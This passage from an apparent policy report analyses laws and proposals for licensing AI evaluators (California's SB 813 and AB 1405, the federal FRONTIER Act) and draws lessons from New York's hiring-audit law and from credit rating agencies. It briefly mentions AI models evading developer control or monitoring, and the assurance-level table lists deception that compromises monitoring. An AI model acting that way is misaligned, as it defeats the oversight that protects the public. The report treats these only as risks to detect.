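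An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must then consider whether the applicant can assess risks and identify suitable measurements for them, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is independent. The law does not list which harms count, so in principle one IVO could specialise in loss of control and another in dangerous medical advice, each with its own methods. Universities and non-profits can apply as well as companies.

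The agency's criteria will determine whether this variety survives. The agency must align them with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable, which gives accountants an early advantage. It must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It should consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, along with academics, auditors and others, "as appropriate", but consumer, labour and civil society groups have no guaranteed place in the working groups.

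Including engineers from rival companies should make it harder for one developer to write rules that suit only itself, but rivals also share interests, such as keeping audits cheap and predictable. The law doesn't define "AI safety expert," so the agency could fill those places entirely with people who test models for catastrophic risks, or it could include someone like Narayanan, who thinks safety depends mostly on the system around the model. That choice may influence the criteria more than anything in the law.

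IVOs may accept payment from the companies they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but does not address the more common problem in Gujarat, which was that auditors wanted clients to rehire them the next year.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. The list has no separate entry for outdated methods, although the agency must regularly review its criteria and each IVO must report on its methods every year. An IVO using old methods could therefore keep its designation unless the agency updated its criteria or decided that those methods no longer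 met appropriate standards.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO. The main legal benefit of hiring one arises if someone sues over harm from an AI system, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The developer can tell the court about its audit, and the person suing can argue that the audit was poor. The first version of the bill offered developers much more protection. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

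Dropping that presumption greatly reduced the value of approval. Under the first version, a developer would have had a strong financial reason to use an approved body, and probably to look for the most lenient one. The enacted version gives developers a weaker reason to use the standards the agency identifies. The benefit seems to depend on the standard used rather than on whether the auditor is designated, so an undesignated evaluator who followed the same standard could apparently produce equally relevant evidence.

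### California's compulsory register

The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the enacted text.

Registration mostly requires disclosure, and there is no examination. An auditor must state which Californian laws it audits under and which certificates it holds, and describe itself in no more than 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that includes the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency must publish this information along with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers can therefore compare auditors' stated methods, but a registration number doesn't show that anyone has tested those methods.

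The conduct rules are stricter. Auditors may not examine their own work, and they may not take on an audit if an interest would reasonably impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, while working for the client in the previous twelve months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. An individual may not seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the client for twelve months afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

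Accountants have to register too, but if a licensed accountant or accounting firm follows its own profession's law, code of conduct and standards, the law treats it as having met the rules on independence and the contents of reports. Those rules require the audit team to have any specialised expertise the audit needs. An accounting firm could meet that requirement through the AICPA's general duty of professional competence, while a group of model testers would have to meet it directly. The accountancy board also investigates complaints about accountants that the agency refers to it, and reports back to the agency.

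This partial exemption has a practical justification, since accountants already have an enforceable code and a regulator that can discipline them. A second set of independence rules might add cost without adding much honesty. But the accountants' board has no obvious expertise in whether an AI audit was technically sound, and the law grants the exemption before anyone has shown that accountants are good at auditing AI.

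The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but it must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer a case to the attorney general. The text sets no specific fine for auditing without registration, though the state could presumably use its general enforcement powers.

Cost could still deter small evaluators. The agency can't charge more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but that could be a lot per auditor if few register. If the scheme cost $1 million a year and 40 auditors split it equally, each would pay $25,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small university group might decide that compliance audits weren't worth the fee.

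Friedman expected registers to turn into certificates and then licences, and AB 1405 makes that possible. The agency can adopt additional professional standards on competence that every registered auditor must follow. It could perhaps use this power to require a particular credential or course without a new vote by the legislature. For now, the law restricts entry to a small market, because SB 813 requires no one to buy an audit and the Assembly committee found in July 2026 that California had yet to enact an independent audit requirement for AI. That may soon change. MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as a first step and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

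### Whether the register covers independent research

AB 1405 has no exemption for research. Whether a researcher has to register depends on whether their work counts as a covered AI audit, which the law defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

Most independent research falls outside this definition. A university group that asks a public chatbot thousands of medical questions is measuring its answers, not assessing controls that state law requires. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon probably falls outside it too, because METR was testing what the model could do. The same goes for a red team that tries to bypass a model's safeguards, unless its task is to check whether the company has met a legal duty.

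It is less clear whether reviews of a developer's conduct count as covered audits. California's existing law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If an evaluator went into a company to check whether it had followed its framework, that would look very much like a covered audit. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are close to this, though METR judged the company's reasoning more than its legal compliance. An evaluator could not avoid registration by working for free, because the ban applies to anyone who conducts a covered audit.

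A court would probably not require an academic to register as an auditor for using leaked documents to argue that a developer had broken its framework. The law's definition of an AI auditor does not expressly require the developer to have commissioned the audit, but it does require the auditor to assess a system on behalf of a third party. Several of the auditor's duties, such as giving the company a report, also imply a working relationship with the company. Moreover, requiring the academic to register would raise serious questions about free speech.

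The agency could remove most of the doubt with a regulation that exempted research done without an agreement with the developer. Until it does, a cautious university lawyer may advise researchers to avoid the word "audit" or questions of legal compliance. That would be a loss, though a much smaller one than if the register covered model testing in general.

SB 813 raises the opposite problem. It borrows nearly the same definition and describes an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, meaning someone who conducts covered audits. A strict reading would exclude evaluators who only test models, including some of the best ones. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register with the agency, so the legislature seems to have wanted model testers to be eligible.

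### A federal licence

Licensing has made less progress. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study. The most detailed proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a licence for IVOs and apply different rules to developers of different sizes.

A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would need a yearly compliance audit from a third party. The auditor would not need a licence, but it would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed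 them.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its methods and measurements, its procedure for correcting faults, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe.

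Requiring approval of "every element" of a plan is a demanding test. Suppose a plan has 20 elements, and the official is 95% likely to approve each one, independently of the others. The chance of approving the whole plan is only 36% (0.95²⁰). If copying elements from approved plans raised the chance for each to 99%, the whole plan would have an 82% chance. In practice, officials would probably let applicants revise their plans, and their judgements of different elements would not be independent. Even so, an applicant with one unusual method would have a strong reason to replace it with a familiar one. The first few successful plans could become the standard even if no committee adopted them.

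Very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on work. If the Under Secretary never approved an applicant's plan, the duty would never begin. A developer that disliked the scheme could therefore benefit from arguing that every applicant's methods were inadequate, and given the state of the science, it would often have a good case. If only one IVO were licensed, it could have the market to itself.

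An IVO could lose its licence on an unusually large number of grounds. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that the IVO's plan was misleading, that the IVO had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, that it had lost its independence, or that new technology had made its methods obsolete. The last ground partly addresses the concern about entrenchment, since an IVO could not rely indefinitely on a suite of tasks that the latest models had mastered. But the Under Secretary would decide which methods were obsolete, with advice from expert panels on particular risks. If one school of thought dominated a panel, its members could sincerely regard their rivals' methods as out of date.

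An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. The only exception would be if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's failure to act was to blame. This would give IVOs a reason to be thorough, but also to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of. Developers might then have trouble telling which recommendations matter.

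People harmed in a catastrophe would have much less power over an IVO than the Under Secretary would. The bill would make licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small evaluators might not take on the work, because one claim could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, a careless IVO would face little risk beyond losing its licence.

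The reporting rules address some problems in current engagements. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have to provide unredacted records, and the IVO would have to disclose any material limits on its access. The public version could contain redactions, but an official could ask for a review of any that seemed excessive. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. This resembles Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill doesn't require these assessments to be random or to come from a different IVO.

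The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire. In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER bill calls only for rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are and what keeps new ones out of the market.

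Unlicensed groups could still study models with a developer's permission, because the licence would cover only legally required assessments. They could also work as subcontractors to an IVO. A small biology laboratory might welcome this, since the IVO would handle the application and the official reports, but the laboratory would have to meet the same obligations for its part of the work, and the IVO would decide whether to hire it.

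### How a definition decides what evaluators look for

A licensed IVO would assess protection against "catastrophic risk", so that term's definition matters more than any question about technique. The bill covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list:

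- giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator described earlier has ten days to study a chatbot and must choose one of four tests. Only two of them concern causes on this list: whether the chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen and whether it evades monitoring. The other two are whether it gives dangerous medical advice in languages other than English and whether lonely users come to depend on it. Bad medical advice could injure 10,000 people and still fall outside the definition, because giving it isn't one of the listed acts. Congress would have settled the dispute about which harms come first, at least for this licence.

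The definition also affects the choice of method, because help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available. An evaluator therefore has to compare the model with what people can already find, which favours uplift studies over a simple count of dangerous answers. This partly builds in the view that a model matters only for what it adds. A licence applicant would struggle to justify a plan to fail any model that discussed pathogens.

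There are good reasons for a narrow list. An elected legislature has a better claim than a professional committee to decide which harms require compulsory assessment, and a regulator that covered every harm might cover none of them well. Other laws can deal with medical advice or discrimination. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already uses nearly the same thresholds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed compulsory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate these risks. The first three correspond closely to the bill's list. A licence built on the bill's priorities would suit evaluators who already share the leading developers' main worries, though the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic wrote those priorities.

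The definition would also affect funding. Very large developers would have to keep paying for assessments of the listed risks, while studies of emotional dependence would still rely on grants or goodwill. This could draw graduates toward jobs assessing the listed risks. The Under Secretary could force an IVO to abandon an obsolete method, but the bill's powers to adjust its coverage concern only the size of models and developers. Adding a new kind of harm would apparently take another Act of Congress, so the list of harms could change much more slowly than the methods for detecting them.

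The definition of acceptable protection is harder to apply. A model passes if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and the only danger is a pandemic that kills one million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that US agencies use, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. An evaluator who puts the probability of the pandemic at 0.1% gets an expected cost of $10 billion and passes the model. One who puts it at 1% gets $100 billion and fails the model. Competent evaluators can easily disagree by that much, and no existing test would show which of them is right.

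### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's supporters say it would avoid rules that differ from state to state, so a final version could override parts of the Illinois and California laws.

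The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since it was introduced and referred there on the same day. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for the committee to consider amendments in September, and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

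## What happened when law fixed one method or a few firms

The FRONTIER Act would let an official approve both evaluators and their methods, and nobody knows how that would turn out. Two existing American schemes, each more rigid in one respect, have run long enough to produce results. New York City told auditors of hiring software which number to calculate. From 1975, federal financial regulators accepted credit ratings only from a short list of firms. Neither scheme involved an exam, so they are evidence of how law can affect methods and entry to the market, but not of how an exam affects the people who take it.

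### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law took effect in July 2023.

The law itself contains no formula. It asks for a test of "disparate impact", which means that a practice has worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The city's consumer protection department chose the formula in a rule it adopted in April 2023. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out a selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool put forward. The auditor then compares each rate with the highest one:

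impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool puts forward 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York City adopted the ratio without the threshold, so an employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.2, complies with the city's law if it publishes the figure, though it could still be sued under other laws.

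New York's rule fixes part of the audit method but is much looser about who may be an auditor. Auditors need no licence or certificate. They must be capable of impartial judgement and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

### What the ratio misses

Suppose a tool ignores the applications and picks 40% of each group at random. With enough applicants, every impact ratio will be close to 1.00, the best possible result. The tool is useless to the employer and unfair to the strongest candidates, but the ratio measures only the share of each group that is selected. A tool could also pick the best-qualified men and a random selection of women at the same rate and still score 1.00.

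For tools that give candidates a score, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, 18% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.11. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that neither this measure nor the one in an earlier draft, which compared average scores, can reliably detect bias. It gives an example from real recruitment data.

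The rule also doesn't require auditors to report how uncertain a ratio is. One of the city's worked examples has 168 applicants and calculates ratios for groups of four, in which one person's score can change the group's rate by 25 percentage points. An exam candidate would probably lose marks for presenting these ratios without confidence intervals. Auditors can't leave these groups out, because they may exclude only groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and four applicants are slightly more than that.

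These calculations are the legal minimum. Auditors may also check whether a tool picks good candidates or how it treats older or disabled people.

### What auditors did with the minimum

Few published audits seem to have gone much further than the law required. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Nearly all gave results only for the groups that the law required. But according to *Auditing Work* (2024), an earlier study led by Groves, some published reports included wider assessments of how a company managed its AI.

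Audit firms had a commercial reason to audit only what the law required, since an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for more. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain that their company, Eticas.ai, tailored its broader auditing framework to the law's requirements and turned the result into a software product. They discuss the limits of those requirements in the same paper, so they knew that more was possible.

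The audits weren't comparable even though the rule named a measure. An impact ratio calculated as defined can't exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The rule lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and some of the test data were randomly generated scores. An audit based on random scores would give almost any tool a good result, because the scores contain no information about the tool.

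*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule leaves auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors found these decisions hardest. For *Auditing Work*, researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Auditors described vendors that withheld data and clients that had never recorded applicants' race or sex. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that anyone acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave "stellar results".

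The auditors also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought an auditor should not also advise a client on how to fix its tool, while others sold both services. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor. The city had specified the arithmetic, which was the easier task, but these disputes continued.

### Whether employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output more than on any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each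 employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

People interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition. This was closer to capture than to entrenchment, and it probably reduced the number of audits far more than the choice of measure did. Some employers also stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

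The published results probably make the tools look better than they are, because several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Nearly all of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were 0.8 or higher, while 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' later, larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the audit would have a 56% chance of containing at least one such ratio.

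In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI, a consulting firm that produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

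The fixed measure therefore explains only part of the law's failure. Weak enforcement and a narrow definition would have weakened a law with a better measure too. But the measure helps explain why so many audits examined the same things, and why employers could comply without anyone asking whether their tools chose good candidates.

### Whether a bad first rule led to a better one

One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* defended the law as "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The argument is reasonable, because the law gave auditors paying clients, and some auditors used the work to persuade those clients to keep better data or give more staff a say in how the company used AI. The law also made enough audits public for researchers to find their faults. Groves and colleagues later heard from practitioners that standards both enable and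 constrain assurance, as New York's rule did.

So far the improvement has been small. The city changed its measure for scores from averages to medians while drafting the rule, which delayed auditors and added to their work, but it seems to have left the measures alone since the law took effect. As recently as November 2026, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) described New York as requiring impact ratios. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change the ratio. The city council has also considered a bill that would require third-party validation before companies could sell AI systems. Tomkowitz (2026) opposed the bill on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*.

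Auditors' habits don't seem to have changed much either. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of those successors used the same auditor and the same type of data. Connecticut has drawn on New York's law, whose audits were supposed to improve with practice, for its own law, which takes effect in October 2027. It keeps the requirement that employers notify applicants and employees but doesn't require them to commission audits, although courts may consider evidence of testing for bias (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

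The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that Local Law 144 had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party auditing that made hiring fairer. That seems right for the law's first years. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but they would contain the same ratios unless the city changed its rule or auditors chose to do more.

### A closed list of rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC wanted brokers to hold more capital against riskier bonds, so it needed somebody to judge which bonds were risky. It relied on "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch as qualifying. Some restriction on which agencies counted made sense, because otherwise a new agency could have sold top grades to anyone who wanted them.

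The SEC created the category for one narrow purpose, but other authorities soon adopted it. Over the following decades, regulators came to use the recognised agencies' ratings to decide what money market funds, insurers, pension funds and banks could buy or how much capital they needed. A bond without a recognised rating lost many potential buyers, so companies that wanted to borrow often had to hire a recognised agency, whatever they thought of its work.

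New agencies found it very hard to join the list. The SEC did not define the term in its rules, and its staff dealt with applicants by letter. The staff mainly wanted evidence that the market already recognised an agency nationally, which was difficult to show while the agency's ratings had no regulatory use. The Justice Department criticised this requirement in 1998 as a barrier to competition. The SEC recognised only four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, and by 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. It then recognised DBRS in 2003 and A.M. Best in 2005, which brought the list to five members thirty years after it began.

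Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid, applied in 1998 to join the SEC's list of recognized rating agencies and had to wait until 2007. During that wait, the three large agencies rated Enron's debt as investment grade until four days before the company went bankrupt, while Egan-Jones had downgraded it to junk several weeks earlier. One good call doesn't prove Egan-Jones was the better agency. In 2013 the SEC barred it from rating some kinds of bond for at least 18 months because it had misstated its experience in an application, so there was a case for checking entrants. But for those nine years, regulators who relied on the list could not use even Egan-Jones's accurate ratings.

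The closed list became more harmful with each rule that depended on it. If only the rules on brokers' capital had used it, a bad list would have been a fairly small problem, and the SEC could have replaced it. By the 2000s, replacing it meant rewriting rules across much of the financial system.

### Who paid for the ratings

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying, a problem Friedman had already noticed for private certifiers. The change began before the SEC's list, so the list didn't cause it, but the list did guarantee the agencies customers, many of whom wanted a high rating more than an accurate one.

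The worst results came from mortgage securities. Investment banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid agencies to rate the bonds. A few banks supplied most of this business and could take their next deal to a rival agency. By 2006, Moody's earned about 44% of its revenue from rating mortgage bonds and similar products. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

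Payment was one cause, and the agencies' data was another. Their models drew on years in which American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide, and an honest analyst with independent funding might have made the same mistake. But the rules spread the damage, since banks and funds had bought these bonds partly because of ratings that their own regulators relied on.

### What changed when Congress opened the list

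The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 gave rating agencies a formal route to registration, with published requirements and a deadline for the SEC's decision. It also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Ten agencies were registered by 2008, but they had already rated most of the mortgage bonds that failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove reliance on ratings from their rules and required the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year.

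Congress largely kept the existing method of payment. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securitised bonds, much as auditors were assigned in Gujarat. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never created such a board.

The number of agencies on the list doubled between 2005 and 2008, but the market changed much less. The three largest agencies had issued roughly 97% of outstanding ratings around 2010 and about 95% in the early 2020s. These figures probably understate the change, because a rating can remain outstanding for many years and most ratings are of government debt, where newcomers do little business. Newcomers have done better with new securitised bonds. Kroll, one of the most successful newcomers, entered in 2010 by buying a small agency that was already registered.

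The large agencies kept their position partly because investors knew their grades and could compare them over decades. Many private contracts and investment guidelines also named these agencies, and Congress had not told private investors to rewrite those documents.

More competition doesn't necessarily make ratings better. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch won more business, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. When issuers choose and pay the agency that rates them, a new agency can give them another place to shop for a good rating. Opening the list of recognized agencies earlier might have done little to prevent the inflated mortgage ratings, though it would have made regulators less dependent on three firms' opinions.

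The defence of an imperfect first rule is slightly stronger here than in New York, because Congress eventually opened the list and reduced the government's dependence on it. But opening the list took 31 years. Reducing the dependence took 35, and happened only after a financial crisis.

### How far the two cases apply to AI evaluators

None of the American laws and bills on frontier AI prescribes a single metric for evaluators to calculate. If a regulator chose one, it would probably become outdated much faster than the impact ratio. A selection rate will mean the same in 2030 as in 2023, while METR's task suite was nearly saturated within months of being enlarged.

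In another respect, frontier AI should be easier to regulate than hiring. New York has thousands of employers that can decide privately that the law doesn't cover them. Laws on frontier AI apply to a few large companies, mostly through thresholds such as annual revenue, so it would be obvious if one of them published no audit. Developers could still buy only what the law lists, as New York's employers have, especially where a bill defines the harms as narrowly as the FRONTIER Act does.

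The rating agencies are a closer precedent for California's designated verifiers. For now, a designation has about as narrow a purpose as the SEC's list had in 1975. That could change if insurers, government buyers and other states began to require an assessment by a designated verifier. Each requirement might be sensible alone, but together they could give a few organisations control of the market. But California must publish criteria for designation, which the SEC did not do for its list, and the federal bill would require yearly reports on obstacles to new entrants.

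Mistakes about which evaluators to trust could also last longer in AI than in bond rating. Thousands of bonds default or pay in full, so anyone can compare the agencies' grades with what happened. Evaluators of catastrophic risk have almost no comparable record. A list of AI evaluators drawn up now would also rest on much shorter reputations. The three agencies on the SEC's first list had been rating bonds for decades, whereas most AI evaluators are only a few years old.

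Credit rating agencies and AI evaluators are less alike in what they produce. A credit rating is a short grade, so it is easy to write into other rules. METR's reports are long and heavily qualified, and it would be hard to base an insurance rule on one. The FRONTIER Act's finding that a model has "acceptable" protection would be much easier to use in other rules, because another regulator could require it.

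## Ways to certify competence without fixing one doctrine

New York's rule held auditors to one measure, and the SEC's list made regulators dependent on a few firms. A body that certifies AI evaluators could try to avoid both mistakes through rules on what its certificate covers, who controls it, how long it lasts and what people may do without it. Other fields have tried most of these safeguards, and several of them conflict with one another.

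### Certifying less

The simplest way to avoid entrenching one doctrine is to leave disputed questions out of the exam. A certificate could cover conduct, such as declaring conflicts of interest and reporting what the tests left out, and the statistics that all schools of thought accept. Candidates would have to know that the difference between scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may be due to chance, but they wouldn't have to take a position on whether loss of control matters more than bad medical advice.

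AI evaluators already have a standard that mostly covers conduct. In December 2025 eight groups, including METR, AVERI and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. Brundage and colleagues describe its first standard, AEF-1, as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Anyone can check a published report against such a list, and evaluators don't have to take an exam.

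However, a certificate that covers only the basics may tell buyers little they didn't already know if nearly everyone passes the test. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the content has to be general enough to stay relevant as the field changes, yet precise enough to be meaningful.

Conduct rules can still be useful, because certificate holders have something to lose. But the threat of decertification did little to keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, so for a certificate with few requirements, a good investigator matters more than a hard examination.

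### Separate tracks

Groves and colleagues recommend modular "tracks", and one of their interviewees suggested tracks in technical testing, risk management and law. Privacy professionals have a similar system. Many start with a general certificate from the IAPP, and those who move into health care can add one in health information security.

Tracks reduce entrenchment because a specialist in testing safeguards doesn't have to learn the answers expected of an accountant, and a certifier can add a track without rewriting the others. They also discourage people from working outside their competence. Groves and colleagues worry that someone with a general AI certificate might wrongly approve a system for a bank or hospital whose particular risks they don't understand.

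Someone still has to decide which specialisms should have a track. If a certifier offers tracks in biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none in emotional dependence, buyers will find certified people only for the first three. Small tracks are also hard to examine well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations employ a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. If 200 of them split evenly among five tracks, each examination would have 40 candidates, too few for a reliable statistical check on individual questions.

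### Judging finished work

A certifier could also judge evaluations that candidates have already done. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) dropped a similar plan for ethics consultants, in which raters had found it hard to agree. AI evaluators would be easier to judge in one respect, because their work often leaves code, transcripts and scores that let a rater rerun an analysis, whereas an ethics consultant's meeting with a family can't be repeated.

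To prevent one school from setting the standard, each portfolio could go to two raters, one who shares the candidate's approach and one who doesn't. The first can judge whether the candidate used the method well, and the second whether the conclusions follow for a reader who doesn't already accept the method. If they disagreed, a third rater would decide, and the certifier would publish how often raters disagreed for each school. Candidates could describe their own approach, as ASBH's pilot allowed, so that the certifier wouldn't have to guess it.

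Reviewing portfolios would take a lot of expert time. If 200 people applied and each rater needed two days per portfolio, the first two readings alone would take 800 days, or nearly four people working full time for a year. Non-disclosure agreements would also be a problem, since a developer may not let anyone see an evaluator's best work. Candidates could submit studies of public models instead, but these wouldn't show how they handle a developer's secrets or pressure to soften a finding.

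### The frontier auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues have published the most complete plan for a system of frontier AI audits. They propose certifying auditors in tiers, accrediting the organisations that employ them, and requiring auditors to state how much confidence each audit can support, using four levels of assurance. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical engagement | Estimated cost | Who would audit | What the audit could miss |
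|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months, on one system | $300,000–$600,000 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least several months, on systems and company practices | $1 million or more | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs |
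| 3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, with money from someone other than the developer | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

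The plan would make level 1 the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One level 2 audit for each of the six companies in the White House Accord would cost at least $6 million in total, which they could easily afford.

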